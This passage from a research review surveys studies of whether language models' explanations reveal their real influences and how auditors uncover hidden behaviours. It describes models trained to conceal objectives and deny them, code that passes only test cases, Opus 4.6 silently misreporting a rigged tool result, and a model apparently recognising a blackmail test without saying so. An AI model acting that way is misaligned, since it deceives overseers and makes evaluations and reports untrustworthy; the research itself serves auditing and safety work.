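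Even so, some explanations misled all five predictors. These explanations, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, made up about 7% of those from frontier models and up to 15.1% of those from small ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

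A plausible explanation might help the predictors even if the model that wrote it had no information about its own workings. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
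| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

*Averages over the three strongest models in each family.*

The models' own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, and explanations from outside models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain could come from a sensible account of why any competent model would give that answer. Such an account would help least where a model has an unusual bias.

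### Why explanations can be useful and still omit a bias

In Arcuschin's experiment, about 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions flipped when the applicant's religion changed, so someone who always predicted "no change" would be right about 86% of the time. Knowing that Claude favours minority religions by 3.7 points would barely improve these predictions, because it does not identify the borderline applicants whose decisions will flip. Fully admitting the bias would therefore have almost no effect on the NSG, but an explanation that correctly describes how Claude weighs debt against income could raise it a lot, even if it left out religion.

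The two studies also differ in what they change. Mayne and colleagues change whatever details happen to differ between real records, while Arcuschin's team change one suspect attribute thousands of times. Only the second kind of test can reveal a small bias. Such a bias may matter a great deal to the people it affects, since a shift of a few percentage points across a million applications would alter tens of thousands of decisions.

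Mayne's team found no sign that models' explanations were especially misleading about protected attributes. When models predicted people's incomes, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes to sex, race or age did not. However, explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. The team notes that its measure is an average, so it cannot provide assurance about the worst cases.

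An investigator can reasonably use a model's explanation to learn the main criteria behind a decision, but to rule out a small bias, they still have to change the suspected attribute and rerun the model.

### Stereotypes in the reasoning itself

The length of a model's reasoning may contain information that its wording does not. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured reasoning length using a version of the Implicit Association Test. In the original psychological test, people press keys to sort words and faces, and they tend to respond faster when a pairing fits a stereotype.

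In their version, the prompt tells a model to sort men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then gives it a name such as Steve. The researchers count the reasoning tokens the model writes before it answers. In their illustration, a model uses 64 tokens to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

Five models were given ten such tests. In most of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B wrote more when the instruction contradicted the usual association. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more when the instruction matched the usual association for race and gender, probably because its safety training led it to object to the stereotyped pairings.

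A model may reason for longer because it is double-checking an instruction that contradicts patterns common in text, so longer reasoning does not show that it would treat Steve unfairly. The ten tests also included harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and longer reasoning when these pairings are reversed is not evidence of discrimination against anyone.

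Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found some evidence that models' associations are linked to their decisions. They measured associations in ten models, and stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical tasks. Chain-of-thought reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations. By contrast, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching on reasoning reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings. The effect varied with the model and the kind of bias, which may explain the disagreement.

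*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* describes cases in which a model's reasoning relies on a stereotype as its main justification. Anyone who reads the reasoning can catch this bias, but a method that looks only for unverbalised bias would miss it.

### Whether explanations differ between groups

A model could treat two applicants alike but explain its decision more fully to one of them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested five models on 80 scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a demographic cue, usually a name. The prompt stated the decision, so the models had to justify a choice they had not made. The experiment therefore measures the quality of the justifications but not their faithfulness.

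Veldanda reports highly significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. However, the test used the absolute difference between the two explanations, which is above zero whenever they differ at all. Any small edit to a prompt can change the length of the response, so the result would probably be significant even if the models treated every group equally.

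The signed differences show whether one group's explanations consistently scored higher than another's. Women's explanations were 17.3 words longer than men's on average and contained more distinct reasons. Muslims' explanations contained 1.55 fewer reasons than Christians', but this comparison used only eight scenarios. None of the five measures shown differed significantly by race or age, and tone did not differ significantly for any group. Of the 25 signed comparisons, 4 were significant, when chance would produce about one. This is weak evidence that explanations differ by gender and religion.

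Qwen3 32B had by far the largest differences in length, sometimes writing fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for another. Part of this may be an artefact, because Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens and then removed Qwen's reasoning text. If the reasoning used up most of the limit, little would remain for the explanation.

Veldanda also told Qwen and GPT-OSS-120B to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the absolute differences in length or tone. But if much of the difference is random, an instruction about fairness would probably not remove it.

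### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

If explanations omit influences because training never rewarded disclosing them, a developer could add that reward. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted either a random word into a question or a phrase such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer and 0 if it did not, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward was

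r = 1 if M = I, and r = 0 otherwise.

The model earns a reward for mentioning a cue that changed its answer and for leaving out one that did not. Half of the training examples contained influential cues, so a model that mentioned every cue would earn the reward only half the time, whereas it could pass a test that counted only influential cues.

The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether a cue changed the model's answer (I) and whether the explanation mentioned the cue (M). For example, if a cue changes 50 of 100 answers, and the explanations mention it in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. After training on random words, the correlation reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

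Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their answer. When the cues were random words, this training raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from about zero to 0.537 for Llama. But the trained models still did not mention the cues when asked to explain their answers, which suggests that disclosing an influence has to be trained separately from detecting it.

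The results for teachers' opinions are harder to interpret because the paper gives the same scores for both kinds of training (0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen), which may be a reporting error.

A developer cannot train a model to disclose a bias that nobody has noticed, so the usefulness of this training for finding bias depends on whether a model trained on some cues will disclose others. Llama models trained on random words did slightly better at disclosing a teacher's opinion, with a correlation of 0.178. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A model trained this way might therefore reliably report planted hints and still omit an applicant's religion from its stated reasons.

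Some of the improvement may not come from better disclosure. Cheah and colleagues labeled which cues were influential before training and did not update the labels. The model's decisions could have drifted toward the old labels, which would raise the correlation even if the explanations were no more honest. The explanations also became shorter, which reduces false mentions but gives readers less to check.

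### Whether a model can observe itself

Training a model to disclose what influenced it works only if the model can detect those influences. Otherwise, it can only infer its reasons as an outside observer would. The ability to detect one's own internal states is called introspection. Conversation alone is a poor test of it, because a model trained on human writing can describe inner states convincingly whether or not it detects any.

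In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report their own internal states. He added the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and checked whether the model reported it. Models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context.

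A model may also detect tampering that it denies. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt accurately described how AI introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, 1.05 bits compared with 0.61. Identifying nine equally common concepts perfectly would take about 3.2 bits, so the model was still often wrong.

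These results depend partly on what counts as introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. A model might infer its temperature from how erratic its text looks, but another model could make the same inference from the same text. They found that models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one.

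The standard suits the search for bias. An investigator can often test a suspected influence with a single extra run, so a model's self-report is most useful for finding influences that nobody thought to test. Models' own explanations had a small advantage in Mayne's experiment, which is some evidence of privileged knowledge but does not show that models can identify such influences.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of experiments with injected concepts and repeats several of them on a wide range of models. Shiller found the results messy. Other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection, and he concludes that these factors generally undermine the case for it. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to the leading companies, and outside researchers cannot inject concepts into them. Shiller therefore thinks researchers with access should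 have to show that their models really differ from the open ones.

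## Audits of hidden and unplanned behaviour

A developer checking a new model may not know what to look for, unlike researchers who plant a bias in a model or test a lie detector. Researchers imitate this situation with an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a concealed behaviour, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it with a given set of tools. Because the first group knows what the behaviour is, it can count how often investigators find it with each tool.

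### From human teams to automated investigators

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes the auditing game that most later work builds on. The model in the game exploited errors in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained to do this. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as preferences for chocolate in recipes and against telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

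Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. The teams' techniques included checking which features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were active. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this model relied crucially on access to its training data, which contained documents describing the flaw the auditors were looking for. Investigators outside a company would seldom have that access. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly in evaluations.

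A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore replaced the teams with investigator agents, language models that question the model being audited, use tools and report what they find. Researchers can run an agent from scratch hundreds of times and compare its success with and without each tool.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to make such comparisons on many models. Its 56 main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The 14 hidden behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws, and exclusively positive feedback for researchers from Anthropic.

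Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to admit to it. An automated questioner extracted confessions, a second language model rewrote them to remove the revealing parts, and the researchers trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, the training also penalised the original confessions, which made these models less likely to confess.

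The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could hold ordinary conversations with the suspect in every run, and in most runs it had one additional tool. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, with ten guesses per run.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering toward honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
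| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

In prefilling, the auditing agent writes the first words of the audited model's answer. In user sampling, the audited model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. All three may get around training that taught the model to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant. They made almost no difference on their own, but became the three best tools when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

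White-box tools raised the average success rate only on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and whose training had not penalised confessions. On these models, the rate rose from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% averaged over five white-box tools. One of the five, honesty steering, did about 11 percentage points worse than conversation alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models trained on demonstrations, again without a penalty for confessions, the rate was 33.5% with white-box tools and 34.4% without. Where training had penalised confessions, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained models.

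The best individual results show that these tools can help but are seldom necessary. With conversation alone, the agent discovered one document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of governments raised this to 8, and activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, raised it to 14. But prefilling and text completion with a helper each raised it to 15 without access to the internals. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with a helper exposed this favouritism in 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried claiming to work at different AI companies.

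Text completion may have succeeded largely because of how the researchers trained the models. Its success rate reached 86.6% on document-trained models that had not been penalised for confessing and 82.6% on those that had. These models had learned their behaviour from raw text, so asking them to continue raw text could make them reproduce parts of the documents. A company's model that picks up a bias by accident is unlikely to have been trained on thousands of documents describing that bias. On the hardest class, models trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

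### Why evidence did not always lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without making the auditing agent more successful, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the agent used its tools poorly. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

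Tools could also distract the agent. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the suspect model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. This made some behaviours easier to find and others harder. The agent discovered the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without, but its successes with a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering was worse because it often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent pursued these confessions.

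Interpreting relevant evidence was harder for the agent than finding it. One suspect model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which someone who already knew about the cheating would recognise as a strong clue. The agent instead asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A tool's success in a test where the judge already knows the hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help an auditor.

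Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of helper to matter less as agents improve. A better agent might also get more out of noisy white-box tools, so AuditBench's rankings may not hold for stronger agents.

The researchers also found a flaw they had not planted. In 20.3% of the audit transcripts they sampled, the suspect finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply. They discovered this by having a language model scan the transcripts for odd behaviour, and traced it to an error in the training data for the models penalised for confessing. After correcting the data, they retrained those models and repeated all the experiments. Reading outputs was enough to discover this flaw, but the models had been trained to hide only the planted behaviours.

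### Recovering secrets from activations

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on narrower hidden behaviours. In the Taboo game, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. The oracle must name the word using activations from a prompt that doesn't contain it. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In a second game, models followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, and the oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52%.

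Black-box methods also did well in these games. The best one had the suspect model write the user's turn, starting from words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method in two of three games. But they often gave wrong answers, and because they aren't trained to express uncertainty, an auditor can't easily tell which answers to trust.

In a further test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. An agent using the oracle's descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the training but not that the model's behaviour had become harmful. A higher score may not have been possible, since most of these models behaved well outside the subject they were trained on. An earlier method did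 equally well but took about 100 trial runs to tune for each task.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model from the original auditing game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations without being asked a question. The agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA's training text contained nothing about the invented Oxford study, but the NLA started as a copy of the suspect model, so its parameters already held some knowledge of it.

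The agent could succeed without access to the model's training data when it used an NLA, but not reliably when it used SAEs. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the success rate with an NLA at 12% to 15%, four or five times that of the baselines. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, but they helped it connect those habits to a common cause. The choice of layer also mattered, because NLAs that read activations two-thirds of the way through the model produced no mention of reward models.

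A simple search sometimes did better. When the agent could search only the model's early training text, it often typed "reward model", found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and gained nothing from the NLA. It did worse when it could also search the later training data, because it wrongly expected to find the cause there and searched mainly that data.

Training a new NLA for every suspect model takes a lot of compute, and later studies suggest it may not be necessary. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained on ordinary models to Taboo versions of those models. When three models with different secret words were given identical text, the NLA named the right word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, a difference the text could not explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural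 Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave NLAs the differences between the activations of Taboo models and their originals, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. On models trained on harmful advice, this approach beat a black-box baseline but not the best methods for comparing two models' activations.

### How a model organism's training changes the result

These successes may depend on flaws that are unusually easy to detect. Training a model intensively on one subject can leave a trace in its activations even when it processes unrelated text. Julian Minder and colleagues took the average difference between the trained and original models' activations, amplified it, and added it to a model's activations. This often made the model's output reveal what it had learned. Mixing unrelated data into the training made the method less effective.

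Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this problem in 61 small models with about 1 billion parameters each. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the amount of training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model simply because its quirk was stronger.

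One of the methods was more realistic than usual because it imitated a company whose ordinary data happens to contain a bias. The researchers altered some of the data in the stage where the original model had learned people's preferences, rather than adding a separate stage of training at the end. They also made 96 further models by distillation, in which one model learns a quirk by imitating another's outputs.

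Results from activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and its variant, the Jacobian lens, varied greatly depending on how the model was trained. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The realistic method often produced quirks that were harder to detect, and distillation usually made them much harder to detect. Otherwise, no training method was consistently the easiest or hardest to audit across quirks, tools and types of model. A high score on one set of model organisms is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find a natural bias, although large models may behave differently from the small ones in this study.

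Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 published models that had learned a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Some of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, because they had been trained only on one-word answers. An auditor could wrongly conclude that asking models for explanations is useless, when the training caused the failure.

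Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens tended to reveal more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This counts against the idea that damaged models are simply easier to examine with white-box tools.

They then built models with biases closer to those a medical model might pick up. These versions of Llama 3.1 8B tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or give Asian patients low doses. To limit the damage, the researchers averaged each trained model with the original:

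W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ holds the original parameters, W₁ the trained ones, and q is between 0 and 1. For one model with the age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while general measures of quality moved back toward the original's. The bias became too weak for the experiment only at 0.6 and below.

An agent audited 163 of these models after seeing ten answers that showed the bias, which is more help than it got in AuditBench. It identified racial bias most easily, then gender bias, then age bias. Honesty steering, SAEs and the Jacobian lens all helped the agent find racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding age bias.

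Without white-box tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model's chain of thought openly used the patient's race, gender or age. Training had taught these models which answer to choose but not how to reason, so it had not taught them to hide the bias. A model trained not to mention race might be much harder to audit.

The relationship between realism and auditing was also inconsistent. Among models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those that answered medical questions more accurately. Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of the original's conversational ability. These correlations don't show that the damage caused the differences, but they suggest that lowering all existing scores by a fixed amount wouldn't be enough to correct for unrealistic training.

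### Testing the tools on behaviour nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* looks for odd behaviour in ordinary models rather than in model organisms. Its method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour, and changes parts of the prompt to find the cause. A separate judge then checks how well the experiments support the explanation. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

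In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, its first argument, then adds the second. With arguments of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the arguments "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

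The error was just as common when the function appeared without the rest of the program, so the surrounding code did not cause it. Renaming the arguments "upper" and "lower" gave an error rate of about 57%, which supports the conclusion that names suggesting a range mislead the model. Gemma was wrong about 73% of the time even when a comment explained what the arguments really did.

CHIVE also finds unfaithful reasoning that nobody planted. Given a list of 14 television shows and asked to write a story about two of them, Qwen3-8B always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 answers.

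The researchers turned such experiments into a test for activation-reading tools. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out claims with results in between because chance could affect the label. Renaming Gemma's arguments lowered the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims come from explanations that Opus had thought plausible enough to test, so a predictor can't rule them out as obviously implausible.

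A predictor model used the original conversation to estimate the probability that each claim was true. It then repeated the task with up to five calls to one of three tools. The table gives its AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
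| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without a chain of thought, and for the full set of claims before the researchers filtered out vague or unreliable ones. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, but this did not help.

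### What the descriptions left out

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but rarely said that one caused the other. A judge model looked for explicit statements of cause in the NLA's descriptions for 479 true claims and found them for 3, or 0.6%. Checking every token of the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%.

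Vaguer clues were more common. The judge found at least one supporting description for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. These clues help distinguish true claims from false ones, but the transcript already contained nearly all of the same information. Adding the clues to the transcript-based predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

The descriptions still influenced the predictor, mainly by making it more likely to predict that edits would have no effect. With an NLA, Opus's accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. In one example, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals with a tool and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had not named. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor identified this source when given only the transcript. But the NLA's descriptions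 mentioned famous streamers, and with them the predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and predicted that changing the default would not matter.

Defenders of these tools often say the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. *Would this change your answer?* tests this claim on four published cases in which NLAs had suggested why a Claude model behaved strangely. The researchers described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The tools may still suggest ideas nobody would think of, but these four cases are poor evidence that they do.

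### Training a model to predict the effect of an edit

The same experiments can serve as training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims respectively, to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including ones with prompts from a different source, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. The larger model had carried out its own investigations, so it could not simply have learned from a stronger model.

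This training also carried over to planted hints, although the training data was not designed for them. In one test, users described a personal dispute and added their own view of who was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing this opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model still predicted a change too rarely, and identified only 11% of the influential opinions. Even so, the training transferred more broadly than earlier training on planted hints, which researchers had reported carried over only narrowly, for example from one hint format to another.

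The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Better predictions therefore did not require a model to observe itself. This is consistent with doubts about introspection in language models, though other researchers have found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task.

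Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy in saying whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. A developer would therefore get more reliable information by asking such a model about one suspected influence at a time.

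### Why planted and natural behaviour differ

The researchers think the tools succeed on planted secrets because an auditor can look for something that doesn't belong. If "moon" is active while a model processes a prompt about something else, the auditor can flag it without understanding how the model uses it. In the randomNum case, "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so a tool that reports them adds nothing. The auditor needs to know that those words caused the error, and the tools almost never showed this.

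The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of test also involve different questions. In an auditing game, the question is what a model is hiding, while in CHIVE it is whether a given edit would change an answer. A tool might do badly at the second task even on a planted behaviour. Testing both questions on the same models would help to show how much of the difference comes from planting the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing have designed tests for several auditing tasks, such as telling whether a misleading hint caused an error and whether a model recognises that it has made something up.

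The researchers excluded steering and patching from the CHIVE test because intervening on the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Their negative result therefore does not apply to white-box methods that intervene. It also does not show whether the activations lack information about causes or existing tools fail to extract it. The researchers suggest training the tools on CHIVE's data, which might settle this.

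They also acknowledge that nobody needs a tool for the task itself, since anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt. They intend the task as a stand-in for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test without saying so. A tool that fails on this task, where researchers can check its answers, deserves less trust on questions where they can't. However, the strength of that inference depends on how closely the task resembles those harder questions.

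The resemblance is limited for small biases. CHIVE investigates only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of answers, and labels a claim true only if the edit changes that rate by at least 50 points. The preference for minority religions that changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 points was therefore too small to be included. Nothing in these results suggests that the tools would do better on an effect that small.

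## Evidence from models in development and use

AI companies also use these methods on new models before release and on released models while people talk to them. Investigators have no known answer to check their findings against, so they have to confirm each one in some other way.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one of these conversations. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the first plausible cue in the prompt, a mention of vodka. The model had apparently inferred from faint and misleading evidence that the user was really a Russian speaker.

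The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also counted how often the descriptions named each language in five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The language the model eventually used appeared early and often, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. This made them suspect that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they later found such examples.

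The training data is the best of these checks because it does not depend on interpreting the activations. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be an even better check. The case also resembles the biases discussed earlier, since the model inferred a personal attribute that the user had not stated and gave a different answer because of it. However, anyone who saw the Russian answers would have noticed the problem, so the NLA helped explain it but did not discover it.

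In another case, Opus 4.6 gave a misleading answer. The researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that runs code, which they had secretly rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the user got the right number but had no way of knowing that the tool had returned a different one.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the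 model read the problem, and the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. The graph therefore supports their account of where 491 came from, but it is much weaker evidence about intent, because a model could rely on its own answer whether or not it meant to mislead anyone.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. Reinforcement learning for a Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

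### Suspecting a test without saying so

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle over his affair after learning that he is going to retire it. Opus 4.6 declined, and in one transcript it never mentioned in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. But an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaved well because it suspected a test, the result is a poor guide to what it would do with a real engineer.

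Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion of being tested and looked for matching changes in the descriptions. They took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade each token's description. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the whole transcript as aware. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

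They first compared tests with ordinary use. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as showing awareness of being tested, and in seven of those ten the model's output never expressed suspicion. Dubach puts the share of such transcripts at 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, two counted as showing this awareness, and both were about designing evaluations.

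The researchers then steered the model in six evaluations along a direction associated with being tested. The awareness measure rose in all six, and it fell when they steered the opposite way. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

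These results agree with one another, but all three changes also affect how closely the activations relate to the topic of testing. Adding a "test" direction to the activations would probably make the NLA mention tests even if the direction had nothing to do with whether the model believes it is being tested. Some of the descriptions counted as aware only named a familiar format, such as a "GPQA-style question", which a model could recognise without behaving any differently.

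The rule for counting transcripts also magnifies small errors. If the NLA or the grader wrongly found a reference to a test in one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049. The researchers took the 4% rate for Claude Code as a rough estimate of this false-positive rate, but 2 out of 50 transcripts is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

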